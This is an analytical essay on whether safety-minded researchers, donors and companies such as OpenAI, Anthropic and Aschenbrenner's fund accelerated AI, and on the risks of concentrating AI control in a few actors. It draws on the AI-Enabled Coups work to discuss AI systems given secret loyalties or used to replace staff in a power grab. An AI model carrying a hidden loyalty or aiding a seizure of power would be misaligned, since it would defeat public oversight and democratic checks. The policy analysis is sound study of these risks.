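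Much of the later work that sped up AI came from people who joined OpenAI out of concern for safety. According to Karen Hao's history of the company, Dario Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that it would have a lead. In 2020, a team that included several future founders of Anthropic published GPT-3, which was ten times as large as any earlier model of its type. The head of Google's research division urged colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders refused until after ChatGPT came out. Hao concludes that no other company was ready to spend as much on scaling as OpenAI did. One critic of the safety community guesses that a product like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed.

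The critic may be overstating the gap. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Google announced PaLM, a language model three times the size of GPT-3. So Google was already paying for very large models, though only after GPT-3 had shown that they worked.

The money from safety-minded donors is better documented than the ideas. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit of its $30 million grant to OpenAI to come from a partnership, not from the money. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to help oversee safety and governance. In an early case of leverage weighting, Open Philanthropy thought that work on AI risk would matter disproportionately if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if it did.

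OpenAI originally asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, at a time when most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art. Open Philanthropy planned to review later OpenAI's influence and values and whether the partnership was making a difference, but its list of questions did not include whether the money was speeding up AI.

OpenAI had other donors, and has since said it received about $130 million in charitable donations in total, so the grant was nearly a quarter of them. Suppose OpenAI could have replaced half of the grant, and the other half raised its resources by 10% for three years. With returns of 0.5, OpenAI would have gained 36 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.8 months. If it accounted for a quarter of the field's progress at the time, the field would have gained about two weeks.

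The grant can't have recruited Amodei or Paul Christiano to OpenAI, because Open Philanthropy's disclosures already list both as researchers there. The estimate would be higher if it had brought in key people like them. It might also be higher if the grant had helped OpenAI win Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019, but Hao's account attributes that investment to a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 that partly won over Bill Gates. On that evidence, the work of safety-minded researchers did more to speed up AI than the donors' money.

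### Anthropic and the launch of ChatGPT

Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues, promising to put safety first. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022 but held it back for safety research. It later said it generally doesn't publish work on capabilities because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress.

Claude affected OpenAI even though Anthropic had held it back. Four people cited in a Reuters story published by Inside Retail said that OpenAI had considered releasing a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told staff to produce a chatbot as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later.

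Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a New York Times story from early 2023, gives much the same account. However, it doesn't name the "rival companies" that executives feared would upstage them, and it adds a second motive, that an early release would bring in feedback for improving GPT-4. Willison (2025) cites a Forbes report that OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT, and that its president, Greg Brockman, said nobody there was very taken with it.

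In 2023, a commenter on an online forum guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer, mostly by leading OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner.

Later reporting supports half of this. ChatGPT came out about three and a half months before the date OpenAI had considered. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, as planned, so there is no sign that Anthropic sped up its release.

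The conversion into months of progress is much weaker. Someone replying to the comment objected that releasing a product a few months early doesn't bring transformative AI forward by the same amount, because OpenAI's researchers would have kept working in the meantime and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive in March. The commenter answered that the effects compound, since earlier attention brings money and talent sooner, and these lead to further progress. But a launch in March would also have attracted money and talent, only three and a half months later. Compounding can therefore explain why a release one month earlier would bring transformative AI forward by about a month, but not by much more than that.

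If there is a 70% chance that the rumours about Anthropic were decisive, the expected head start is 0.7 × 3.5 months, or about 2.5 months. If between 10% and 50% of that head start lasts, Anthropic's effect through ChatGPT was one to five weeks. An effect of three to five months would require 120% to 200% of the head start to last.

A debate in early 2023 about reinforcement learning from human feedback produced more carefully argued figures. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Safety-minded researchers at OpenAI had developed it, and the company used it to train ChatGPT. One of the developers and a critic came to agree that ChatGPT might have added about $10 billion to a year's investment in AI, but they disagreed about how much that mattered. The critic put the year's total investment at $200–500 billion.

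| Source of the guess | What it measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Forum commenter | Anthropic's existence, up to mid-2023 | 3–5 months |
| Developer of the method | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Critic of the method | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| Developer of the method | The developer's own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |

The critic's figure is higher mainly for two reasons. The critic thought the new money would go to companies trying to build AGI, and so would speed up AI three to five times as much per dollar as ordinary AI investment. The critic also saw a small chance that the race between Google and Microsoft had made a huge difference. All four numbers are personal guesses, and the developer had an obvious interest in giving a low one.

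A common inconsistency in the second step came up in the same debate. The critic said that supporters of the method had claimed their work was valuable because it might not otherwise have happened, but also harmless because someone else would have done it. The developer answered that others would have done it later, so the work brought forward both its benefits and its harms. That position is coherent, but anyone who holds it and credits the work with bringing safety benefits two years early must also count whatever the method contributed to ChatGPT as coming two years early.

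Anthropic's effect continued after 2023. According to Reuters, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. In late 2025, a powerful update to Anthropic's coding tool led OpenAI to put more resources into its own. The head of Arena, a company that compares AI models, expects each company to respond to every release by the other with one of its own soon afterwards.

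If this rivalry made the field 6–10% faster from 2023 to 2026, the field gained three to five months in those four years alone. The forum commenter's total could therefore be right, or too low, even though the early launch of ChatGPT can't support it. But without Anthropic, its researchers would probably have worked elsewhere, and OpenAI would still have had Google to compete with. The 6–10% must therefore include only the speedup beyond what would have happened without Anthropic.

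### Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay on keeping a lead over China, in June 2024. It warned that AGI was close and, according to Transformer, called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy supply. He then started an investment fund of the same name. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, 2026) describes how he turned the essay into an investment plan, buying shares in power companies and Bitcoin miners.

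kiankyars (2026), in *Situational Awareness LP*, traces the fund through official records. Its legal entity dates from five weeks before the essay. Its reported US holdings grew from $255 million at the end of 2024 to $5.5 billion a year later. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn* gives its later size.

These totals greatly overstate what the fund supplied to AI. By March 2026, its main US fund had raised about $1.8 billion from 93 investors, and much of the rest was investment gains and borrowing. Buying newly issued shares finances a company directly, but when a fund buys existing shares, the money goes to the previous owner. The company then benefits only if the purchase raises the share price, making it cheaper to raise money later.

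Suppose $2 billion nevertheless reached companies building AI infrastructure in a year when they spent $400 billion, and that no other investor would have supplied it. The gain would be 12 × 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.03 months, or about a day. The effect on a single small company could be much larger. The fund owned 9.4% of Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner that also runs data centres.

The fund's forced sales in 2026 probably undid some of whatever help its purchases had given, because such sales push share prices down. In July, its lenders demanded more cash after its leveraged bets fell, and it had to sell a large part of its public shares to the investment firm Citadel. It lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026). Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner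 plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) reports that Aschenbrenner is considering a return to leveraged trading.

The essay may have mattered more than the fund, because it could influence people who control far more money. A huge expansion followed, but some of it was already planned. In March 2024, three months before the essay, press reports described a plan by Microsoft and OpenAI for a data centre that might cost $100 billion. To credit the essay with any speed-up, a planner would need to find companies or officials who changed their budgets after reading it. The public filings show how only one group of readers responded, the fund's investors.

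### Did warnings advertise AGI?

Aschenbrenner's case is part of a wider complaint. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people who warned of imminent AGI wanted to slow AI down but sped it up. He calls their warnings "essentially free publicity" for AI companies, and thinks the warnings convinced the White House that the technology was critical to the nation's survival. He suggests this may partly explain why the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, put so much pressure on Anthropic over military uses of its AI.

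Marcus also argues that the companies' AI can't do what the warnings implied. Recent progress has made that view outdated, but the complaint about publicity doesn't depend on it, because a warning can advertise a powerful technology at least as well as a weak one.

Altman made a similar claim in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic of his company, but DeepMind did meet Thiel at Yudkowsky's conference, and OpenAI's founders did discuss the dangers of AI when deciding whether to start the company.

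The effect of warnings is harder to see after 2022. Google had owned DeepMind for eight years, and its leaders had heard plenty about AGI, but they declared a "code red" only when ChatGPT became popular. ChatGPT gained more than 30 million users in two months, although Altman had introduced it as an early demo with many limitations. People could see that AI was powerful by trying it, without being warned. Warnings probably drew in more money and talent in 2010 or 2015, when few people thought AGI was possible and there was no product to try.

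Aschenbrenner's fund is the clearest recent case of a text about imminent AGI attracting investment. But it is a poor test of how warnings affect investment, because in the essay Aschenbrenner also told readers to build faster and named the industries that would have to grow. Researchers could isolate the warning's effect with an experiment. They could show investors and officials the same evidence about AI's abilities, add a warning of catastrophe for a random half, and ask everyone how much they would invest and what rules they would support. If the warning raised both investment and support for regulation, it might speed AI up at first and slow it down later.

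### Would others have built it anyway?

People who defend these bets usually say someone else would soon have done the same work. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* answers that the harm is much greater than it looks, and that a merely plausible argument isn't enough to justify advancing AI's capabilities. Critics add that each new competitor makes another more likely by showing investors that competition is possible.

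The defenders reasonably object that the largest claims of this kind count the same delay more than once. If DeepMind, OpenAI and GPT-3 were each necessary for an early chatbot, removing any one of them would have caused the same delay, so adding up the three effects counts it three times. The developer in the debate about ChatGPT complained that the critic's way of assigning credit would explain far more than all of the variation in AI investment. A planner judging one bet should imagine removing only that bet, while someone judging the whole safety movement should imagine removing all its bets together and count the delay once.

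Internal records could settle much of this argument. Budgets and plans from Google, Meta and the large Chinese companies for 2019–2022 would show whether they intended to train and release large language models before OpenAI forced them to. For example, if Google had already planned to launch a chatbot in early 2023, the effect of ChatGPT was months, but it could have been years if Google's leaders had rejected a launch indefinitely.

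How much safety-minded people speed up AI also changes over time. They once did a small share of all AI research but a large share of the research by people who believed in AGI, so their choices mattered a lot. Now that belief in AGI is common at the leading companies, one more believer speeds up progress less. Some critics think the effect is still large, because people who think independently about advanced AI figure out what to build next, and others copy them.

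A second defence is that safer leading companies set norms that slow everyone down. In September 2023, Anthropic promised not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had adequate safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within nine months. These policies affect an estimate of speed only if they delayed a model. If a company published the length of every delay its policy caused, those months could be subtracted from the estimated speed-up. Rival companies backed Amodei's call for a joint slowdown, which suggests that one company can influence the others' public positions, but no general slowdown has followed.

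The third defence is that progress is safer while the stock of chips is small. People make a similar argument against a pause, since unused chips could build up during it. Altman wrote in 2023 that he preferred AGI to come soon but gradually, partly because less unused computing power would have built up.

If a button delivered half of the remaining research needed for AGI at once, then stopped research until the date by which people would have done that half anyway, AGI would arrive no sooner, and people would have years to study more capable systems. Real research would have this effect only if the early progress did not attract extra money, produce new ideas or lead anyone to build more chips.

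The defence therefore depends, like the conversion into months, on whether the supply of chips responds to demand. If supply grows regardless of demand, early research doesn't bring AGI much closer, because later work still has to wait for hardware. If chipmakers respond to demand, early research leads them to build more, so AGI comes sooner and the stock of chips doesn't stay small for long. Critics point out that OpenAI's growing use of chips led Microsoft to build more data centres and Nvidia to increase production, and that Altman later sought huge investments in new chip factories. To measure the response, researchers could compare the expansion chipmakers planned before November 2022 with what they built afterwards, leaving out projects that governments had already agreed to subsidise.

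## Weighing bets on a few powerful actors

A few-actor bet is one that succeeds mainly if a handful of actors come to control the most capable AI. Such a bet usually gives the favoured actor money, staff, legal rights or public trust. Any of these can help that actor get ahead of the others, which makes this concentration of control more likely. For example, the people who backed DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic may have changed who controls advanced AI as well as when it arrives.

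### Why a small group attracts effort

In a few-actor world, a planner has only a few people to persuade, each with enormous influence. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest models. About ten models would decide almost everything. If they shared the decisions equally, a researcher who improved the values of one model would affect a tenth of the decisions, compared with a thousandth if a thousand different models were in use.

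Kokotajlo meant this as a warning. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI system a chosen set of values, so the leaders of those companies might not be able to decide their models' values.

The number of chips required keeps the group of leading developers small. According to a video summary of *AI 2027* that opens the interview, a developer needs about 10% of the world's most advanced chips to compete. At that share, no more than ten developers could compete at once.

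MacAskill and Taylor's Forethought note adds a reason that applies especially now. Many people in AI safety work for or with the leading companies, so those companies are fairly likely to adopt new safety methods and to listen to unusual concerns, such as whether digital minds can be sentient. MacAskill and Taylor expect this influence to shrink as the field gets more crowded, governments take control or the lead moves to China. They think the managers of a government project would be harder to reach than the heads of today's companies.

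### What each bet gives the favoured actor

Someone who joins the leading developer gives it talent. A safety researcher may make its models safer, but a competitor or university loses that researcher. Methods that make a model more reliable also often make it sell better. Joining also gives the company some legitimacy, because officials and job applicants may trust it more if people known for warning about AI risk choose to work there.

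Funding the leading AI developer helps it buy chips. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 share sale. It had committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all on compute and infrastructure, and it orders capacity well before it expects to need it. Unless manufacturers expand production, these orders leave fewer chips for smaller developers.

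A government could go further and combine the leading companies' chips and researchers in a single national project. This would end the competition between those companies and leave planners with one organisation to influence. The project would also gain legal privileges, such as the power to classify its research and priority access to electricity. But Katzke and Futerman warn that strict security could deter the best researchers, and that a rival could more easily destroy a centralised project in a single attack.

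Licensing gives a legal advantage to companies that can afford to comply. Suppose a licence to train large models costs $50 million a year in tests, lawyers and security. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but half for one with $100 million. When Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to a US Senate committee in May 2023, he said it should exempt small companies and less capable models. Such an exemption protects newcomers only until their models are good enough to compete with the leaders' models.

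Some proposals would restrict who may hold strong models, for instance by forbidding developers from publishing the models' weights, the numbers that define a trained model. The companies that already have such models would then decide who may use them and on what terms. University researchers and small security firms, which might have used the weights to find flaws or build defences, would need the companies' permission.

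The most ambitious bet is the coalition of democracies that Dario Amodei proposed in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The coalition would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and deny adversaries the chips and equipment they need to keep up. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support. Amodei hoped that even its adversaries would eventually find it better to join than to compete. He called the best result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union's collapse left democracies dominant.

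The plan moves chips to the coalition through export controls and gives it legitimacy by presenting its lead as a defence of democracy. The coalition might include dozens of countries, but probably only a few companies, most of them American, would build its most capable models. A citizen of a small member state might have no more say over those models than a citizen of a country outside the coalition.

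### A worked example

In this invented example, a world with a few powerful actors has a 50% chance and is worth 0.5. The bet raises that world's value to 0.52, perhaps because a careful researcher improves the leader's safety work, but it also raises the world's chance to 55%. The table shows the gain in points for three possible values of the alternative, a world with many actors.

| Value of many-actor world | Within-scenario effect | Scenario-shifting effect | Interaction | Net gain |
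|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +1.6 |
| 0.6 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| 0.8 | +1.0 | −1.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 |

In every row, the bet does the same good inside the few-actor world. It also makes that world more likely, which is a second benefit if the many-actor world is worse and a harm if the many-actor world is better. The harm outweighs the good once the many-actor world is worth more than 0.72.

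A planner can therefore prefer dispersed power and still make the bet, as in the middle row. There, the bet would have to raise the chance of a few-actor world by 12.5 percentage points to cancel its benefit. In the last row, 3.6 points would be enough.

People who make these bets often say that a few companies will control advanced AI whatever anyone does. If they are right, the bet changes only which companies those are or how well they behave, and it gains 2 points however good a many-actor world would have been. The claim is more plausible for one researcher's choice of job than for a licensing law or a national project, which are meant to determine how many developers there will be.

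The bet could also make the many-actor world worse. If the bet drew good safety researchers away from smaller developers and lowered the value of that world by 0.01, it would lose another 0.45 points, and the gain in the middle row would fall from 0.6 points to 0.15.

### The case for dispersing power

Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI system strong enough to give a country a decisive advantage over other countries would give the people who control it the same advantage over their fellow citizens. A company, the leader of a national project or part of the security services might control it, and any of them would be far better placed to carry out a coup. Democracy would then depend on their goodwill. A project built in a race would also be hurried and secret, so the public would have no say in its design.

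*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how this could happen. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many coups failed because those people refused. AI could replace them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers:

- a head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that person;
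- someone who helps build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty, which it would keep when armies and governments began to use it;
- a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

A single national project makes the third danger worse, because nobody outside it has comparable AI. Relying on one supplier makes the second worse, because one hidden loyalty could then affect every institution that uses that supplier's models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, checking them for secret loyalties and giving several bodies access to the strongest systems. Katzke and Futerman similarly compare a well-designed AI to a soldier who refuses an illegal order. These safeguards have to be in place before a small group gains control, because that group could remove them.

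Concentration of power could do lasting harm even if nobody seizes it by force. MacAskill and Taylor's Forethought note gives three reasons: fewer people with different values would be left to bargain with one another, new moral ideas would meet less competition, and the contest for power would probably favour the ruthless.

MacAskill also argues that a smaller group is less likely to include anyone with good enough values. Suppose 5% of people have such values and a ruling group is a random sample. A group of 100 would almost certainly include at least one such person, a group of 20 would have a 64% chance, and a group of five would have a 23% chance. If ruthless people are more likely to gain power, the real chances are lower.

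The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a more practical objection in *Towards More Cooperative AI Safety Strategies* (2024). He described the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its actions tend to increase its power, whatever its members' motives. His examples include raising large sums, gaining influence in governments and companies, and favouring job and grant applicants who share the community's concerns. Ngo argued that the world has strong defences against anyone who gathers power in this way. He recommended that the community put more effort into being competent and being seen as legitimate.

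If Ngo is right, bets on a few powerful actors provoke opposition that makes them less effective. David Sacks's accusation that Amodei wanted rules to hold back newer companies is an example. Such opposition might keep power more dispersed, but it could also discredit safety rules that would have been useful however many developers there were. A bet can still succeed, since every successful campaign makes opponents, but a planner should subtract the harm from that opposition from the improvement the bet makes.

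Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object in particular to restricting access. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to absorb harm from AI wherever it comes from. They argue that attempts to stop dangerous models from spreading are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a few companies, with nobody else prepared if one of those companies fails or someone steals its model.

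Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually, which would give defenders time to adapt. Their argument is strongest for harms such as fraud and hacking, where banks and software companies can learn from many small attacks. It is weaker for an engineered pandemic, which might kill millions the first time, or for a system that improves too suddenly for defenders to respond.

### The case for fewer actors

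A field with fewer developers may be easier to slow down. In the earlier example, where seven rivals were each 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all seven would do so was 48%. With two rivals, it is 81%. Each developer in a smaller field also has less reason to think somebody else will build the dangerous system anyway.

Agreements among a few developers are also easier to check. If every party inspects every other, five developers form 10 pairs, while fifty form 1,225. A central inspectorate would need far fewer visits, but fifty parties would still have to agree on who runs it.

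Limited access could also prevent misuse. *Forethought*'s estimates for later dates reflect the concern that, as biological capabilities spread, more people could make a superweapon and would have more years to do it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites warnings that AI may help attackers more than defenders, for instance by helping states or terrorists invent biological weapons. If each holder of a strong model had an independent 1% chance per year of letting it reach someone who would misuse it, the yearly chance of at least one such leak would be about 5% with five holders and 63% with a hundred.

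Taylor raises two further possibilities in the Forethought appendix. If one side gained a decisive lead very suddenly, its rival might not yet have considered going to war. And if AI made false but persuasive ideas spread uncontrollably, a state that controlled information might protect people better than an open society. MacAskill relays the second idea but thinks an open society is, overall, more likely to let the best ideas win.

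Having fewer actors does not always reduce racing. Two evenly matched governments can race harder than ten unequal companies. The United States could end competition at home by merging its companies into one project, but China might see the merger as the start of a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also warns that at most one party can win such a race, and it might not be the US. Someone who helps create a winner-takes-all contest in the hope that a favoured actor will win also makes it possible for an actor they like less to win.

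The two sides are partly discussing different reductions in the number of developers. The risks of misuse and failed agreements fall most when the number drops from fifty to five, which removes 1,215 of the 1,225 pairs of developers. The risk of a coup rises most when it drops from five to one, because nobody is left who can check the winner. A planner could support strict rules on who may hold the most dangerous models and still oppose a single national project. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, takes roughly this approach by limiting the most advanced AI while letting firms in several countries catch up.

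### Estimates of extreme concentration

In their Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor estimate the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power (fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything) over roughly the next century, provided AI itself doesn't take over:

| Date of fully automated AI research | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 76% | 80.1% |
| 2035 | 80% | 86.5% |
| 2045 | 75% | 80.1% |

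Both think the danger is lowest in the middle scenario. For 2027, Taylor gives American dominance an 85% chance, with the 22% coup risk given earlier, and Chinese dominance a 10% chance, with a 50% coup risk. The total risk is therefore 0.85 × 22% + 0.10 × 50%, or about 24%, and nearly four-fifths of it comes from the US. By 2045, about nine-tenths comes from China, because China is more likely to lead and Taylor thinks US institutions will be better prepared.

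For 2035, MacAskill gives a 75% chance that some country gains a decisive advantage and an 80% chance that the leader is the US. With a 10% risk of extreme concentration if the US leads and 50% if China does, the total risk is 0.75 × (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%), or 13.5%.

These figures show when a bet such as Amodei's coalition would reduce the danger. Suppose the coalition makes a decisive American advantage 15 points more likely. Of those points, 5 come from cases where China would otherwise have gained the advantage, and 10 from cases where nobody would have. On Taylor's 2027 figures, keeping China from dominating reduces the risk of extreme concentration by 5 × (0.50 − 0.22), or 1.4 points, but creating a dominant country where there would have been none adds 10 × 0.22, or 2.2 points. The bet therefore raises the risk by 0.8 points. On the 2035 figures, where the risk of an American coup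 is 10%, the same bet reduces the risk by 1 point.

The coalition therefore looks better if the US has stronger protection against coups, and worse if the bet mostly creates a dominant power instead of replacing one. This calculation leaves out war, although Katzke and Futerman think a bid for military superiority might provoke an attack. It also counts a coup in the US and extreme concentration of power under China as equally bad, so someone who thinks one is much worse would get a different answer.

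Bets on a few powerful actors may reduce the risk of an AI takeover while raising the risk of extreme concentration, so a planner also needs to compare the two risks. With the earlier invented 60% chance of avoiding takeover in the 2027 scenario, and Taylor's 76% chance of then avoiding extreme concentration, the chance of avoiding both is 0.60 × 0.76, or about 46%. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point raises that chance as much as cutting concentration risk by 0.76 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.3 points. On these figures, helping a careful leader would do harm if it added more than 1.3 points of concentration risk for each point of takeover risk it removed.

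The threshold of 20 people is very low. Taylor notes that power could be concentrated in just 100 people in a world that passed the test, and MacAskill also thinks such a world could be extremely unequal in power. Most few-actor worlds would pass, since even five companies have more than 20 directors and senior managers between them. The odds therefore give the chance of the worst outcome of a few-actor world, not the chance that a few-actor world occurs.

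### Limits on the favoured actor: the case of Anthropic

Someone who bets on a few actors can reply that the favoured actor will be bound by rules. Amodei acknowledged in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI companies are among those who might misuse AI to seize power. Anthropic's structure is one of the most elaborate attempts to restrain such a company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

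Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes a division of power among several groups. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how the share classes work.

| Group | What it controls | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | Doesn't manage the company or set its strategy |
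| Seven co-founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the general vote, enough to elect the other three directors | The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days |
| Holders of ordinary shares | 49.9% of the general vote | Can't outvote the founders |
| Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters | No vote on general matters |
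| Business partners, such as Amazon and Google | A share of profits | No vote unless the law requires one |

The trust's members cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The trust's power has grown. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for it to elect one of five directors at first and three later, and it now elects four of seven.

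This arrangement protects Anthropic well against shareholders who want higher profits. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders' share was meant to do that. Amazon and Google each own more than 13% of the company but have no general vote, according to Zinner. Even after the founders leave, an investor couldn't replace the board quickly, because directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

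The trust protects less well against the founders themselves. Its influence comes mostly from choosing directors and giving advice (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. That could be useful if the trust fell under someone else's control, but it weakens the trust in a dispute with popular founders.

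Even a majority of board seats may not give the trust a majority of votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that in early October one of the trust's four seats was empty. That left six directors, three elected by the trust and three not, and Amodei, the chief executive, had the tie-breaking vote. Until the trust filled the seat, his side could have won any vote that split the board along those lines.

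Outsiders also had trouble finding out what the trust could do. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reported days before the filing that the trust could block important decisions but operated under undisclosed terms. Outsiders can't rely on a check unless they know when its holders may use it and who can take it away.

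### Whether such limits hold under pressure

The best-known test of a board's power over a leading AI company came in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board used its full legal control to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

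This shows that legal control gives little power if the people a company depends on can leave together. Anthropic's trust would face the same difficulty if it tried to dismiss a founder whom the staff supported. It doesn't show that every such check will fail, because OpenAI's directors gave the public little explanation and employees were about to sell shares whose value depended on the company's success.

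Governments can put pressure on a company however its votes are arranged. In February 2026, Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on military uses of Claude or lose a $200 million Pentagon contract. Amodei refused. Supporters of founder control can fairly count this in its favour, since a company that answered to ordinary shareholders might have given way. But the restrictions survived because the company's leaders chose to keep them, and another leader could choose differently. A government could also take over the company's work in an emergency, regardless of the company's charter.

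Competition may be the hardest pressure to resist, because the founders and the trust can both believe that keeping up serves the company's mission. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. He also says that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. The division of votes doesn't limit how fast Anthropic may pursue this plan.

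Anthropic's spending commitments add to this pressure. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. The money from the share sale comfortably covers that, but the commitments total nearly eight times what the sale raised, so Anthropic will need to earn a great deal of money or find new investors. Its suppliers also have contractual rights if it doesn't pay its rent, though there is no sign that they have used them to influence its decisions. A board that wanted to withhold a profitable model for a year would have to consider whether the company could still pay for its data centres.

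In the invented example, the value of a few-actor world depends on how confident the planner is that the limits on its leaders will hold. Suppose it is worth 0.7 if they hold and 0.3 if they fail. With a 50% chance that they hold, it is worth 0.5, as before. A bet that raises the chance to 55%, say by strengthening an independent board, raises its value to 0.52.

Suppose the planner has read an impressive charter and believes the limits have an 80% chance of holding, when the real figure is 50%. The planner would value the few-actor world at 0.62 instead of 0.5. If the many-actor world is worth 0.8, the bet would appear to gain 0.2 points but actually lose 0.4.

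## Counting many people who make the same bet

A planner can value a bet correctly on its own and still misjudge its effect because many other people are making the same bet. One safety-minded engineer who joins a leading AI company hardly changes which company wins or how soon. But the engineer's reasons for joining are usually public, and thousands of others have read them. If a few hundred of those readers also join, the company gains enough people to staff a research department, which could change who wins or how soon.

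The donor in the earlier example, who funded a thousandth of a crash programme, could judge that contribution by evaluating the whole programme. This works only if the benefit and the shift in the odds grow at the same rate when more people take part.

### Where one more group does harm

The invented example starts with a 30% chance of a race. The chance of a good outcome is 40% in a race and 80% without one, or 0.68 overall. Suppose n groups each announce their own programme of safety work for a race. Together they raise the chance of a good outcome in a race by 0.02√n and the probability of a race by 0.005n. In points, that gives:

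total gain = 0.6√n − 0.2n + 0.01n√n

The terms are the within-scenario effect, the scenario-shifting effect and the interaction.

| Groups | Improvement in a race (points) | Rise in the chance of a race (points) | Total gain | Gain from the last group to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | +0.41 | +0.41 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | +0.48 | +0.07 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | +0.48 | −0.01 |
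| 9 | 6.0 | 4.5 | +0.27 | −0.05 |
| 16 | 8.0 | 8.0 | −0.16 | −0.06 |

The benefit grows slowly as more groups join, because the first groups take the best projects and hire the best people, and later groups partly repeat their work. Four groups do only twice as much good as one. The shift in the scenario's likelihood does not slow in this way here, because the rival treats every new programme as further evidence that the other side is preparing to race.

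The fourth group is the first to do harm, but nobody would notice because the total is still almost half a point above zero. Nine groups together still make the world safer, though not as safe as three would. With fourteen groups, the world is worse off than if none had started.

The answer changes if the shift also levels off. Suppose the rival is racing as hard as it can once it has seen four programmes, so the rise in the chance of a race stops at 2 points. The fifth group then adds 0.15 points instead of subtracting 0.03, and sixteen groups together gain 1.76 points. A group thinking of joining a crowded field therefore needs to know whether the rival would still react to one more programme, which can't be settled by how it reacted to the first few.

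### Three ways to count one's own part

Suppose eight groups have started and a ninth is deciding whether to join. If it counts its marginal effect, the difference it makes given what the others do, joining loses 0.05 points, so it should stay out. If it counts its share of what all nine achieve, joining gains 0.03 points (0.27 ÷ 9), so it should join. It could also choose as if for every group that reasons the same way. If all nine must act alike, joining gains 0.27 points and staying out gains nothing, so it should join.

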